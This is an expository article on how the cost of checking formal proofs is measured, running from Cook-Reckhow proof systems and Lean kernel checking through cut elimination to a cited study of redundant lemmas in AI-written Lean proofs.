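# The cost of checking a machine-generated proof: symbol length, step count and checking time

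## What a proof is, what checks it, and three ways to count its cost

A formal proof is a text in an artificial language in which every step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a rule from a fixed list. The rules refer only to the arrangement of symbols, so a computer program can check the proof. Logicians call the language and its rules a proof system, and the program a checker. Similarly, a certificate is data that comes with a computed answer and lets a checker confirm the answer without repeating the search.

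For decades people wrote most formal proofs slowly by hand, but AI systems now produce them in bulk. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) sampled and measured OpenAI's library of machine-written mathematics, which holds 524 projects and 26 million lines in Lean, a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs). Nobody is going to read all of that, so its credibility depends on checkers. How much computation they need depends on how long the proofs are, but length can be measured in several ways, and the results can differ by factors of millions.

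### The Cook-Reckhow definition

The usual starting point is a definition from complexity theory. *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (Cook and Reckhow, 1979) defines a proof system for a set L of true statements as a function f from strings of symbols onto L, where a computer can work out f(x) in time polynomial in the length of x. A string x is a proof of the statement y when f(x) = y, and because f is onto, every statement in L has at least one proof. Ordinary proofs fit this definition: if x is a correct derivation, f returns its last line, and if not, f returns a fixed statement in L chosen in advance, so that it never returns a falsehood. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak, 1998) gives the same condition in a more familiar form, requiring that a polynomial-time computation settle whether a given sequence is a proof of a given formula.

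Checking time is polynomial in the length of the proof, not the length of the statement. For example, a tautology is a formula of propositional logic that is true however one assigns true and false to its variables. Its full truth table is a proof, and a checker can verify it in time roughly proportional to the table's size, but with 30 variables the table has about a billion rows. The definition limits checking time relative to the proof's length and leaves open whether any short proof exists. Cook and Reckhow showed that a system in which every tautology has a proof of polynomial length exists exactly if NP = coNP, that is, if every problem whose "yes" answers have short checkable evidence also has such evidence for its "no" answers. They conjectured that no conventional system achieves this.

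*The Cook-Reckhow definition* (Krajíček, 2019) recounts that Cook and Reckhow also introduced polynomial simulation to compare proof systems. One system simulates another if a polynomial-time procedure translates every proof in the second into a proof of the same statement in the first. This suits theorists, who want results that survive a change of notation, but it is too coarse to show whether a proof can be checked in a practical amount of time. A checker whose running time grows with the cube of the proof's length satisfies the Cook-Reckhow definition, yet on a proof of a million symbols it needs about 10^18 operations, or some thirty years at a billion operations per second.

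### Symbols, steps and time

Symbol length is the total number of symbols in the proof, written out in full in its proof system. Step count is the number of inferences, or lines, however long each line is. Checking time is the computation a specified checker needs to accept or reject the proof. Cook and Reckhow distinguished the first two, using separate notation for the number of lines, the size of the largest line and the length of the whole proof as a string.

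The step count never exceeds the symbol length, because every line contains at least one symbol. The step count does not similarly limit the symbol length, since, as Pudlak points out, a proof with few lines may contain very large formulas. A checker that reads the whole proof must spend some time on each symbol, so checking time is at least proportional to symbol length. (This bound does not apply to probabilistic checkers that read only a few places in a specially encoded proof.) In a system that meets the Cook-Reckhow definition, checking time is also at most a polynomial in the symbol length.

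Checking a proof also takes memory, which Pudlak illustrates by describing a proof presented on a blackboard. Each formula has to stay up until its last use as a premise, so the smallest blackboard on which the whole proof can be presented corresponds to the memory a checker needs. The length of the longest line doesn't determine this size, because many small lemmas may have to stay on the board at once.

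### One small theorem, from script to kernel

Lean makes these notions concrete, and also complicates them. The following example is Aryal's, with new names for the hypotheses:

```
theorem two_steps (a b c : Nat) (hab : a ≤ b) (hbc : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c + 1 := by
  have hac : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans hab hbc
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hac
```

The first line states that for natural numbers a, b and c, if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The rest is the script. Its `have` line proves an intermediate claim, a ≤ c, using the library's lemma that ≤ is transitive. Proof theorists call a lemma inside a proof, like this one, a cut. The last line applies a second lemma, that any number less than or equal to c is also less than or equal to c + 1.

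Source length, the simplest measure, is the number of tokens or lines in the file that an author or a model writes. The token count depends on how names are counted. From `by` onwards, this script has 14 tokens if a dotted name such as `Nat.le_trans` counts as one. Aryal's analysis of source text breaks names into their parts (`Nat.le_succ_of_le` becomes five pieces), and splitting the two lemma names this way raises the count to 20.

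Lean then runs the script. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes elaboration as the translation of what the user typed into a much simpler core language. In that language a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a program of that type, called the proof term. For the example it looks like this, leaving out the types of the variables:

```
fun a b c hab hbc =>
  (fun hac => Nat.le_succ_of_le a c hac) (Nat.le_trans a b c hab hbc)
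```

The transitivity lemma takes five arguments. The script supplied two, and Lean inferred the other three, the numbers a, b and c, during elaboration. The types that the display omits are even longer. Lean represents a ≤ b as a general "less than or equal" function applied to four things: the type of natural numbers, a record of what ≤ means for that type, and then a and b.

One can count the nodes of this term with the grammar that Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, uses for Lean's core language, in which each variable, each named constant, each `fun` and each application of a function to one argument is a node. The inequality a ≤ b then takes nine nodes. The whole term has 55. An author who skips the intermediate claim and writes `exact Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hab hbc)` gets a smaller term for the same theorem:

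| | With the intermediate claim | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source tokens, from `by` | 14 | 8 |
| Library lemmas applied | 2 | 2 |
| Nodes, repeated parts written out each time | 55 | 43 |
| Nodes, each distinct part stored once | 32 | 27 |

Of the 43 nodes in the smaller term, 26 only introduce the three numbers and the two hypotheses. The argument itself occupies 17.

The proof term, without the script, goes to the kernel, the small trusted program that checks it against the rules of the logic. The kernel works through the term and computes the type of each part. Its table of accepted declarations lists `Nat.le_trans` as taking numbers n, m and k, a proof of n ≤ m and a proof of m ≤ k, and returning a proof of n ≤ k. With a, b and c filled in, the first proof must have type a ≤ b, and the kernel finds that `hab` does. It checks `hbc` against b ≤ c in the same way, and the result has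 type a ≤ c. The second lemma turns this into a proof of a ≤ c + 1. Finally, the kernel compares the type it has computed with the statement of the theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing proof checkers, singles out this comparison as the step that decides whether a proof is correct.

Most comparisons in the example end at once, because the two sides are identical. But if a library states the second lemma with "the successor of c" where the theorem has "c + 1", the kernel has to unfold the definition of addition before the sides agree. That computation is quick here, but in general a short term can require a long one, and Carneiro describes the worst-case time for comparison as "galactically large". The kernel can even fail to terminate on terms built for the purpose. Lean therefore does not meet the Cook-Reckhow condition, because no polynomial in the length of a proof term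 bounds the time to check it. The reference manual reports no such runaway case outside code written to provoke one, which is more reassuring for ordinary mathematics than for proofs from an untrusted source.

### What "proof length" can mean in Lean

People who call a Lean proof long may mean its source or its proof term, and either can grow without the other. A single command in the source may run a search that adds thousands of nodes to the term. Neither length includes the proofs of library lemmas. The two lemmas in the example appear as single nodes because the kernel checked their proofs earlier and now only looks up their statements.

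The term has two sizes, shown in the last two rows of the table. Its tree size counts a repeated part each time it occurs, and its shared size counts each distinct part once. The shared size is smaller partly because the kernel replaces variable names with positions, counted outwards from the point of use. This makes the types of `hab` and `hbc` the same expression, which a program can store once.

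In the example the saving is modest. Paulino (2025), in *huge expressions*, a thread on Lean's public chat, brought up a theorem for which it is enormous. The theorem is from the part of Lean's library that translates division of binary numbers into logic gates. Paulino's program for counting the theorem's nodes did not finish, but on another user's machine it used 50 to 70 gigabytes of memory and reported about 28 billion nodes. Lean's own printout gave the shared size as 6,967 and the tree size as 2,575,268,672, which agrees with 28 billion if the counter overflowed at 2^32. The kernel checked the theorem on Paulino's computer in a second or two.

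Logicians knew of this gap long before Lean. Pudlak distinguishes proofs in tree form, where each line can be a premise only once, from proofs in sequence form, where later steps can use a line repeatedly. He notes that the obvious conversion from sequence to tree makes a proof exponentially larger. The lower bound on checking time therefore applies to the proof in the form the checker receives and stores. A checker that exploits sharing may need time proportional to thousands of nodes, while one that walks the full tree must visit billions.

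Checking time in seconds depends on the machine and on what else it is doing, so Lean also measures work in heartbeats. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Timing*, the heartbeat count is the number of small memory allocations that the current thread has performed, and it is meant to make time limits behave alike on different hardware. Users set these limits in thousands of heartbeats, as Lean's library documentation warns, so a limit must be multiplied by 1,000 before it is compared with a raw count. A computation that allocates little memory adds few heartbeats even if it runs for a long time, and Lean provides a function for adding heartbeats to such code by hand. Heartbeats are reproducible and good for comparing two versions of a proof on one version of Lean, but they are much less useful for estimating what a different checker would need.

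### Who is checking

Lemmas, stronger axioms, hints and computation inside the checker can each lower one of these counts while leaving another unchanged or raising it. Which count reflects the work needed to accept a proof depends on who checks it, with what program, how often, and what they are willing to trust.

How much checking a proof file needs depends partly on how far its author is trusted. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks. If the author is working in good faith, the tick marks in the editor are enough. A separate tool replays the stored proofs through the kernel, and the manual recommends running it routinely as a project develops. It can replay every proof from scratch or save time by replaying only some modules and assuming the rest are correct. For proofs that may be malicious, which according to the manual include AI-generated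 proofs that nobody has reviewed, the strictest procedure builds the project in a sandbox, exports the proof terms, and replays them outside the sandbox against a trusted copy of the statement. Lean also lets a proof use compiled code for a calculation and accept the answer. This can be far more efficient than computing inside the kernel, but the user then has to trust the compiler as well, and the external tools cannot check the result.

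The choice of checking program usually matters less. Carneiro's independent checker, written in Lean itself, is between 20% and 50% slower than the official kernel at checking all of mathlib, Lean's main library. That is little extra time for an independent check, especially since work on the checker has already exposed one soundness bug.

A user with limited computing power can run into trouble before the kernel starts checking. OpenAI's library was too large to compile in full on Aryal's MacBook Air, which had 8 gigabytes of memory. Aryal drew 97 of the library's 524 projects at random and had to drop one that stalled for more than 45 minutes.

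## Why the number of steps can understate the number of symbols

An inference rule is a pattern whose letters can stand for formulas of any size. Applying the rule "from A and B, infer (A ∧ B)" counts as one step whether A is a single variable or a formula of a million symbols.

Repeated use of this rule makes formulas grow very fast. Start from the assumption p, call it A0, and at each step join the latest formula to itself:

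```
A0 = p
A1 = (p ∧ p)
A2 = ((p ∧ p) ∧ (p ∧ p))
...
A(k+1) = (Ak ∧ Ak)
```

Each step doubles the formula and adds one ∧, so Ak has 2^(k+1) − 1 symbols, not counting brackets. After thirty steps, the last line has 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647, symbols, and all the lines together have about 4.3 billion. But the shared size of A30 is only 31, because its distinct parts are A0 to A30.

A30 is arguably an unfair example, because the statement is itself two billion symbols long, every proof of it must contain it, and nobody wants to prove it. A more interesting case is a short statement whose proof has few steps but contains enormous formulas. Such proofs exist, since one can add an unnecessary proof of A30 to any proof. It is much harder to determine whether enormous formulas are ever unavoidable in proving a short statement.

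### Abbreviations

For propositional logic, the best answer comes from comparing two kinds of proof system. A Frege system is the ordinary textbook kind, with a finite list of axiom patterns and rules such as modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B). An extended Frege system also allows abbreviations. A proof may at any point add a line q ≡ F, where q is a new variable that stands for F from then on. In the doubling example, these lines would be q1 ≡ (p ∧ p), q2 ≡ (q1 ∧ q1), and so on. Thirty lines of five symbols each, not counting parentheses, define q30, which is equivalent to A30.

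Pudlak presents a theorem due to Statman and to Cook and Reckhow. For every tautology, the fewest lines in a Frege proof and the fewest symbols in an extended Frege proof differ by at most a polynomial factor, if the length of the tautology counts as part of the input.

To turn an extended Frege proof into a Frege proof, one deletes the lines that introduce abbreviations and writes out the full formula wherever an abbreviation occurs. This adds no lines, but the lines may become enormously long. The reverse conversion works because applying a rule depends only on the outermost structure of the formulas. Modus ponens, for example, requires only that one line be an implication whose left side is identical to another line and whose right side is identical to the new one. So one introduces a variable for every subformula within a fixed distance of the top of some line, and rewrites the proof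 using these variables. Each line is then short, however long it was before.

The number of lines in a Frege proof is therefore a reasonable measure of the number of symbols one would need if abbreviations were allowed. The theorem also implies that if some family of short tautologies had Frege proofs with few lines, but every Frege proof of them needed a huge number of symbols, then Frege systems could not simulate extended Frege systems. In 1998 Pudlak called it an open problem whether they can, and conjectured that they cannot. He compared it to the question whether Boolean formulas are as powerful as Boolean circuits, which can use an intermediate result many times. So it was easy to write a proof with few lines and billions of symbols, but nobody had proved, for any short tautology with a few-line proof, that every proof must have that many symbols.

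Line counts are also more sensitive than symbol counts to the choice of rules. Pudlak notes that a Frege proof of the formula p ∨ ¬p preceded by 2^n negation signs needs a number of lines proportional to 2^n, even with abbreviations. Adding a substitution rule, which lets one replace the variables in a proved formula by any formulas, reduces this to a number of lines proportional to n. One substitution into "q implies q with 2^k negations in front" gives "q with 2^k negations implies q with 2^(k+1) negations", and chaining the two doubles the number of negations in a constant number of lines. For n = 30, the rule shortens the proof from roughly a billion lines to perhaps a hundred. Yet the system with substitution and the system with abbreviations are equivalent up to a polynomial when proofs are measured in symbols.

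### Large terms and unification

In first-order logic, long terms can also add to the symbol count. Terms are names built from constants, variables and function symbols, such as f(c, c). The rule "from A(t), infer that there is an x with A(x)" removes the term t, so t can be far longer than the statement the proof ends with.

For example, consider the statement that there are objects x1 to x30 such that x1 = f(c, c), x2 = f(x1, x1), and so on up to x30 = f(x29, x29). It has about 240 symbols, leaving out brackets and commas. The obvious proof writes out each object in full as a term built from f and c. It takes 30 instances of the axiom t = t, joins them with 29 conjunctions and introduces 30 quantifiers, which makes 89 lines, but the term for x30 has 2^31 − 1 symbols. A better proof avoids long terms by first proving the lemma that for every x there is a y with y = f(x, x), then using it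 thirty times.

How large might the smallest proof have to be, given that a proof with few lines exists? Krajíček and Pudlák (1988), in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs*, studied this for Gentzen's sequent calculus, a standard system for first-order logic in which each line may list several formulas. If a statement of m symbols has a proof with k lines, then it also has a proof within the following size, at least when k and m are large:

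| Kind of proof | Upper bound on symbols |
|---|---|
| No function symbols in the statement | 2^(m + O(k)) |
| Function symbols with one argument, no lemmas | k^3 m^2 |
| Function symbols with up to c ≥ 2 arguments, no lemmas | c^(km) |
| Function symbols, lemmas allowed | A tower of exponentials whose height grows with k + m |

(O(k) stands for at most a constant multiple of k.)

These bounds come from a proof's skeleton, which records the rule used at each line and the lines it was applied to, but not the formulas. Each use of a rule gives an equation between unknown formulas or terms. Solving these equations is called unification, and the most general solution uses the smallest terms that satisfy them. Those terms can still be large. The equations x1 = f(x0, x0), x2 = f(x1, x1), and so on up to x30 are short, but the solution for x30 contains more than a billion copies of x0.

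Krajíček and Pudlák proved that the depth of the solution, meaning how deeply its terms are nested, is at most the total size of the equations. A term of depth d has d + 1 symbols if every function takes one argument, but up to 2^(d+1) − 1 if functions take two, which is why the table goes from a polynomial to an exponential. The tower in the last row appears because the method first removes all lemmas from the proof, which can lengthen it enormously.

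It's unclear how much of this growth is real. Krajíček and Pudlák had no technique for proving lower bounds, and even for proofs without lemmas they could not rule out a bound proportional to km. They also left open whether a tower of some fixed height would be enough for the bound in the last row.

### Searching for k symbols and for k lines

A computer can decide by brute force whether a given statement has a proof of at most k symbols, because there are only finitely many strings of that length to check. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, discussed in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021), Gödel asked how far one can improve on brute force. He wrote that if the time needed grew only like k or k^2, a machine could take over a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. He considered such slow growth quite possible. In *On Gödel's theorems on lengths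 of proofs II*, Buss (1995) proved a lower bound that Gödel had stated without proof, which is that for first-order logic, no deterministic machine can always decide the question in time that grows more slowly than k. Buss also showed that the problem is NP-complete even for propositional logic, so no polynomial-time method exists if P ≠ NP.

Brute-force search fails when we ask for a proof of at most k lines, because infinitely many formulas could stand on each line. For a fixed k, however, there are only finitely many proof skeletons. Krajíček (1989), in *On the Number of Steps in Proofs*, also showed for a broad class of systems that a theorem with a k-step proof has a k-step proof in which connectives and quantifiers are nested at most a constant times k deeper than in the theorem. No such bound is available for the terms.

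When a proof may use lemmas, the equations for the unknown terms can involve substitution into a term that is itself unknown, and such equations can encode arithmetic. For example, if replacing a by S(a) in the unknown term T gives the same result as putting S in front of T, then T must be one of a, S(a), S(S(a)) and so on. These terms can stand for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and substituting one of them for a in another adds the two numbers. A more complicated set of equations expresses multiplication. Unification problems of this kind can therefore express any polynomial equation in whole numbers, and by a theorem of Matiyasevich, no algorithm can decide in general whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution.

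Buss (1989), in *The Undecidability of k-Provability*, used a variant of this encoding to show that the k-line question is undecidable for the sequent calculus if the language has a one-argument function symbol, a two-argument one and enough relation symbols. For any set of numbers that a computer can list, there are a formula A(x) and a fixed k such that A(n) has a proof of at most k lines exactly when n is in the set. If the set consists of the code numbers of programs that halt, an algorithm for the k-line question would solve the halting problem. Buss adds that the argument does not carry over immediately to every other formulation of first-order logic. Farmer had shown that the question is decidable for proofs without lemmas.

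This is consistent with the table, even though every row gives a computable bound. If a k-line proof exists, searching through all proofs up to the bound will find a proof, but as Pudlak points out, it might have more than k lines. In general, one cannot minimise the number of lines and the number of symbols at the same time.

### Kreisel's conjecture

The best-known problem about counting steps concerns Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Suppose that for some property φ there is a fixed k such that Peano arithmetic proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, each in at most k steps. Kreisel's conjecture is that Peano arithmetic then also proves "for all x, φ(x)". With symbols in place of steps the supposition could never hold, because only finitely many proofs have at most k symbols. With steps it can, since the numeral for n, which is 0 with n successor signs S in front,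 fits on one line however large n is. (Buss doubts whether Kreisel ever conjectured this, or only posed it as a problem.)

According to *Kreisel's Conjecture with minimality principle* (Hrubeš, 2008), the intuition behind the conjecture is that a proof about a huge number n in a few steps cannot use the specific structure of n. Parikh proved the conjecture in 1973 for a version of Peano arithmetic that treats addition and multiplication as three-place relations ("x plus y is z") instead of functions. Successor is then the only function symbol, so every term is a row of S's in front of a variable or 0. Parikh first bounded the number of connectives, as described above. He could then express the existence of a k-line proof in Presburger arithmetic, the decidable theory of addition alone.

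When addition is a function symbol, a proof with few steps can depend on what n is. Yukami found that Peano arithmetic proves every true equation of the form n + m = (the numeral for their sum) in a bounded number of steps, even though computing a million plus a million directly takes about a million uses of the recursive definition of addition. It follows that every even number can be proved even within a fixed number of steps. Although "all numbers are even" is false, this is not a counterexample to the conjecture, because the odd numbers have no such proofs.

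Whether the conjecture holds depends on details that most mathematicians would consider irrelevant. Hrubeš reports that, with the usual induction axioms and a schema for equality, it is true if successor and addition are function symbols and multiplication is a relation, but false if addition, multiplication and subtraction are all function symbols. The case with successor, addition and multiplication as function symbols was open. Hrubeš proved the conjecture, regardless of the choice of function symbols, for an axiomatisation that replaces induction with the principle that if a property holds of some number, there is a least number of which it holds. Baaz announced a proof of the original conjecture in the 1980s, but according to Pudlak, the programme had succeeded only for a weaker theory by 1998. In *k-Provability in PA* (2021), Santos and Kahle still described the conjecture as open.

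### When counting steps is enough

A step count is the number of inferences in an argument, regardless of what they are about. Pudlak describes a game that illustrates this. A Prover wants to establish a formula, and an Adversary maintains that it is false. In each round, the Prover picks any formula and the Adversary must call it true or false. The Prover wins when the answers violate the truth table of some connective.

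Given a Frege proof, the Prover can ask whether the first half of the lines are all true, and keep halving until it finds a line that the Adversary calls false after accepting every earlier line. The Prover then forces a contradiction by asking about that line's premises. The number of rounds the Prover needs is proportional to the logarithm of the smallest number of lines in a Frege proof. A question takes one round however long its formula is, so the number of rounds does not measure symbol length. The same game can characterise symbol length only if long questions count for more than short ones.

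The size of the formulas matters for checking unless it is limited. The simplest limit is on the length of a line. If no line has more than b symbols, a proof of k lines has at most bk symbols. For example, in resolution, a system common in automated provers, each line is a set of variables and negated variables, so with n variables a line has at most 2n members.

A checker can instead keep formulas in shared form and compare them by their memory addresses. In the doubling example, it then does a small, fixed amount of work at each of the thirty steps. More generally, the argument behind Krajíček and Pudlák's depth bound also implies that the most general solution of a set of unification equations has no more distinct parts than the equations. A k-line Frege proof that uses the most general formulas its skeleton permits therefore has a shared size roughly proportional to k plus the length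 of the theorem.

Proofs that people and machines produce need not use the most general formulas. A line of the form F → F, an axiom in many systems, can contain a formula F with a billion symbols and hardly any repetition. Sharing repeated subformulas then saves little, and the checker has to read nearly all of F to accept one step.

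## How lemmas shorten proofs, and how well AI-written proofs use them

A lemma saves work when a proof uses it more than once. Without the lemma, the proof has to repeat the lemma's argument at each use, and each repetition includes the proofs of any further lemmas the argument relies on. Gentzen showed in the 1930s that any proof in first-order logic can be rewritten without lemmas. Around 1980, Statman and Orevkov showed that the rewritten proof can be far too long to write down.

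### Removing a cut

A line Γ ⊢ C in the sequent calculus means that C follows from the assumptions in the list Γ. The cut rule joins two such lines:

```
from   Γ ⊢ A   and   Δ, A ⊢ C   infer   Γ, Δ ⊢ C
```

The cut rule combines two subproofs, one that proves the lemma A and one that uses A to reach C. As Pudlak notes, the rule is essentially modus ponens when Γ and Δ are empty. The lemma A doesn't appear in the conclusion, so the final line doesn't show which lemmas the proof used.

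Gentzen's procedure starts with a cut that has no other cuts above it, and pushes it up towards the axioms:

- If the last step of either subproof does not concern A, make the cut before that step instead of after it. If the step has two premises and both depend on A, each premise needs its own cut, and therefore its own copy of the proof of A.
- If the last steps of both subproofs concern A, replace the cut with cuts on the parts of A. Suppose A is B → D. Then one subproof has derived D from B, while the other has proved B and derived C from D. Feed the proof of B into the derivation of D, and feed the result into the derivation of C. This takes two cuts, but on shorter formulas.
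- If either subproof is just an axiom, the cut does nothing and can go.

Cut elimination terminates because each new cut either has a simpler formula or has shorter subproofs above it. In Lean, a proof p of a claim h, followed by an argument q that uses h, becomes the term `(fun h => q) p`. Eliminating the cut replaces every h in q with p.

In a cut-free proof, every formula is part of the theorem, apart from the terms that fill its variables. According to *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues, 2014), computer-generated proofs typically contain only material from the theorem, because the search space is much smaller when the prover doesn't have to invent lemmas.

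*Investigations into the Complexity*, an Oxford monograph on proof search, gives a small example of how a proof grows without lemmas. The four assumptions "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or C" and "not A or not C" contradict each other. A proof with a lemma derives "not A" from the last two, then uses it with the first two to get both B and not B. A cut-free proof, which cannot use lemmas, splits "A or B" into cases and refutes A in the first. In the case of B, it splits "A or not B" and has to refute A again. Storing repeated lines once does not help, because the second refutation carries B as an extra assumption, so none of its lines match those of the first.

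Repetition like this can grow exponentially. One example is the family of formulas expressing the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Carbone and Semmes, in *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, recall that these formulas have polynomial-size proofs with cuts but need exponential-size proofs without them.

### Doubling with lemmas

Hetzl and colleagues give a first-order example that is easier to follow. Assume that a has some property P, and that whenever x has P, so does f(x). The goal is to prove that P still holds after f is applied 2^n times, starting from a. Without lemmas, a proof must use the second assumption 2^n times, once for each application of f. With lemmas, one first proves that whenever x has P, so does f(f(x)), then uses that result twice to prove the same for four applications, and so on. Each lemma takes a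 fixed number of steps, so the length of the whole proof in steps is proportional to n. For n = 30, thirty short lemmas replace 1,073,741,824 uses of the assumption.

The lemmas reduce the number of steps from exponential to linear, but they reduce the symbol length only to about its square root. The statement to be proved contains 2^30 copies of f, so no proof of it can be short. The cut-free proof must include every instance of the assumption in full, and together these contain exactly 2^60 copies of f, or about 10^18. The proof with lemmas needs a modest multiple of 2^30 symbols.

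### Towers of exponentials

Statman and Orevkov found statements that are themselves short and for which the loss is much worse. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, sets out a version of the argument. Take some basic axioms for addition and powers of two, along with a property I that holds of 0 and passes from each number x to x + 1. The goal is to prove that I holds of a particular huge number, such as 2^65536, written as a tower of powers. The short proof defines a series of stronger properties:

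```
J0(x)  =  I(x)
J1(x)  =  for all y, if J0(y) then J0(y + 2^x)
J2(x)  =  for all y, if J1(y) then J1(y + 2^x)
...
```

Each of these properties, like I, holds of 0 and passes from x to x + 1. J1 holds of 0 because adding 2^0 means adding 1, and J0 survives that. It passes from x to x + 1 because adding 2^(x+1) is the same as adding 2^x twice. The same two arguments then work for J2, and so on up the series. Also, if J1 holds of x, then J0 holds of 2^x, as one sees by taking y = 0. So each step down the series exponentiates the number:

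```
J6(0),  J5(1),  J4(2),  J3(4),  J2(16),  J1(65536),  J0(2^65536)
```

Six rounds of short lemmas reach a number with 19,729 digits. Each property contains two copies of the one before, so J6 contains 64 copies of I, which is manageable. For longer series, Buss notes that logicians can rewrite the properties so that their length grows only linearly with their position in the series.

A cut-free proof can only go from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on. If it never used the instance "if I(m) then I(m + 1)" for some m below the target, we could interpret I(n) as "n is at most m". Every assumption the proof used would then be true and its conclusion false, which is impossible for a valid proof. The proof therefore needs at least 2^65536 instances. The same argument applies to proofs that use lemmas without quantifiers.

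Each property added to the series adds another exponential, so no exponential tower of fixed height bounds the growth. In Pudlak's formulation, the nth statement has a proof of size polynomial in n, but the number of lines in any cut-free proof of it is at least a tower of n exponentials.

The height of the tower depends on how complicated the lemmas are. The depth of a formula is the number of connectives and quantifiers nested inside one another. If the lemmas have depth at most d, removing them produces a proof whose size is at most a tower of height d + 1 with the original proof's height as the top exponent. Orevkov's examples needed a tower about d/4 high and later ones about d/2. Buss raised this to d minus a constant, which nearly matches the upper bound. Lemmas whose only quantifiers are "for all", like those in the doubling example, shorten a proof at most exponentially. According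 to Hetzl and colleagues, any greater saving requires lemmas that alternate "for all" with "there is".

Boolos (1984), in *Don't eliminate cut*, turned this into an argument about which logical systems people should use. In Aryal's summary, Boolos gave an inference that one can prove in a few pages by establishing a handful of lemmas, and showed that no cut-free derivation of it could be written down in the physical universe. Heck (2022), in *Explosion and Cut Required*, quotes Boolos's conclusion that "sustained ordinary reasoning cannot be carried on" in systems where one cannot appeal to earlier results. Heck also quotes Harvey Friedman on a relative of the example above, in which the target is a tower of eight 2s. Friedman estimates about ten pages of ordinary mathematical text with lemmas, and says that a cut-free proof would not fit in the solar system. (A different example by Boolos,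 from 1987, which Ketland (2022), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, formalised in fourteen lemmas, compares first-order with second-order logic.)

### When a claim is worth naming

Most lemmas inside real proofs are far more modest, and simple arithmetic shows whether they save anything. Suppose a claim has a proof of |p| steps and the rest of the argument uses it u times. Without a name for the claim, its proof appears u times and takes u|p| steps. With a name, the proof appears once, each use takes one step, and introducing the name takes one more, which makes |p| + u + 1. Naming the claim therefore shortens the proof exactly when

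```
(u − 1)|p|  >  u + 1
```

If a claim has a ten-step proof and is used three times, naming it takes 14 steps, compared with 30 for repeating the proof at each use. Naming a claim that is used only once always adds two steps, however long its proof is. With two uses, naming the claim saves steps if its proof has at least four steps. A named claim that is never used adds its entire proof plus one step.

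Aryal uses this rule to decide which claims in a Lean proof are worth keeping. The rule counts steps but not the claim's statement, which Lean's proof term also contains. In the first section's small theorem about a ≤ c + 1, the unnecessary intermediate claim added 12 nodes to the term, 9 of them to state "a ≤ c". When length is measured in symbols, a claim with a long statement needs a longer proof or more uses to be worth naming.

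### Measuring real proofs

Aryal's study applied these ideas to large libraries of Lean proofs. The AI-written proofs came from the sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's library, with about 36,000 theorems, and three smaller collections: Math Inc's Gauss formalisation of sphere packing, AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition, and Harmonic's Aristotle solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). For comparison, Aryal used mathlib and two human research projects, which formalise Carleson's theorem and sphere eversion. All of them were compiled against the same version of mathlib. The measurements below cover proofs of at least ten steps.

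For each proof, Aryal computed three sizes: the proof as written, the proof with every cut eliminated, and the proof with only those of its author's cuts that satisfy the saving rule. Three quantities, measured in bits, compare them:

```
cut compression   κ = log2( cut-free size / written size )
compressibility   χ = log2( cut-free size / best size )
redundancy        ρ = log2( written size / best size )
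```

It follows that κ = χ − ρ. One bit is a factor of two, so a proof half the size of its cut-free form has κ = 1. Compressibility, χ, is how much the author's claims could shorten the proof if the author kept only the useful ones, and redundancy, ρ, is how much the other claims lengthen it. If redundancy exceeds compressibility, κ is negative and the proof is larger with its cuts than without them.

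These measures don't count repeated arguments that the author never named. So Aryal also eliminated every cut, searched the result for identical subproofs, and named each one when doing so saved more than it added. The realized share is the saving from the author's own cuts, excluding the wasteful ones, divided by the saving from this procedure.

| Collection | Proofs measured | Proofs with a cut | Cuts used exactly once | Compressibility (mean bits) | Redundancy (mean bits) | Proofs larger with their cuts | Realized share |
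|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 143,448 | 17% | 74% | 0.029 | 0.015 | 13% | 73% |
| Human research | 3,195 | 33% | 77% | 0.063 | 0.028 | 26% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 25,928 | 47% | 82% | 0.035 | 0.071 | 40% | 31% |
| Sphere packing | 3,553 | 54% | 88% | 0.022 | 0.188 | 50% | 14% |
| Putnam | 353 | 73% | 86% | 0.056 | 0.174 | 67% | 30% |
| IMO | 29 | 69% | 86% | 0.056 | 0.159 | 55% | 33% |

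OpenAI's system states many claims that don't shorten its proofs, and it repeats arguments instead of stating them once as lemmas. Its proofs achieve only a small share of the shortening that lemmas could provide. Length alone does not explain this, because mathlib still achieves a larger share among proofs of similar size with at least 30 nodes.

The gap between 40% and 13% arises largely because OpenAI's proofs contain cuts nearly three times as often as mathlib's, and only a proof with cuts can be larger because of them. Among proofs that have cuts, about 85% of OpenAI's are larger with them than without, compared with about 76% of mathlib's. Human authors also use most of their claims only once, to organise an argument, but they do so in fewer proofs.

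The amounts behind the realized share are small. Useless claims make OpenAI's proofs about 5% longer on average, and naming the repeated arguments would save roughly another 5%. Removing the useless claims and naming the repeated arguments would together shorten OpenAI's average proof by about 10%, mathlib's by just under 2%, and the sphere-packing proofs by about 20%. (These are geometric means, calculated from Aryal's averages in bits.) Better naming would at least halve the size of 1.1% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 0.1% of mathlib's.

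### Automation and length

The median OpenAI project has 27 steps per theorem and the median mathlib project 18.5. Human research code has 29, so AI-written proofs are not unusually long for work aimed at a particular result. What sets OpenAI's projects apart from the human ones is the number of intermediate claims, at 1.20 per 100 steps against 0.64. (Mathlib has 0.36.)

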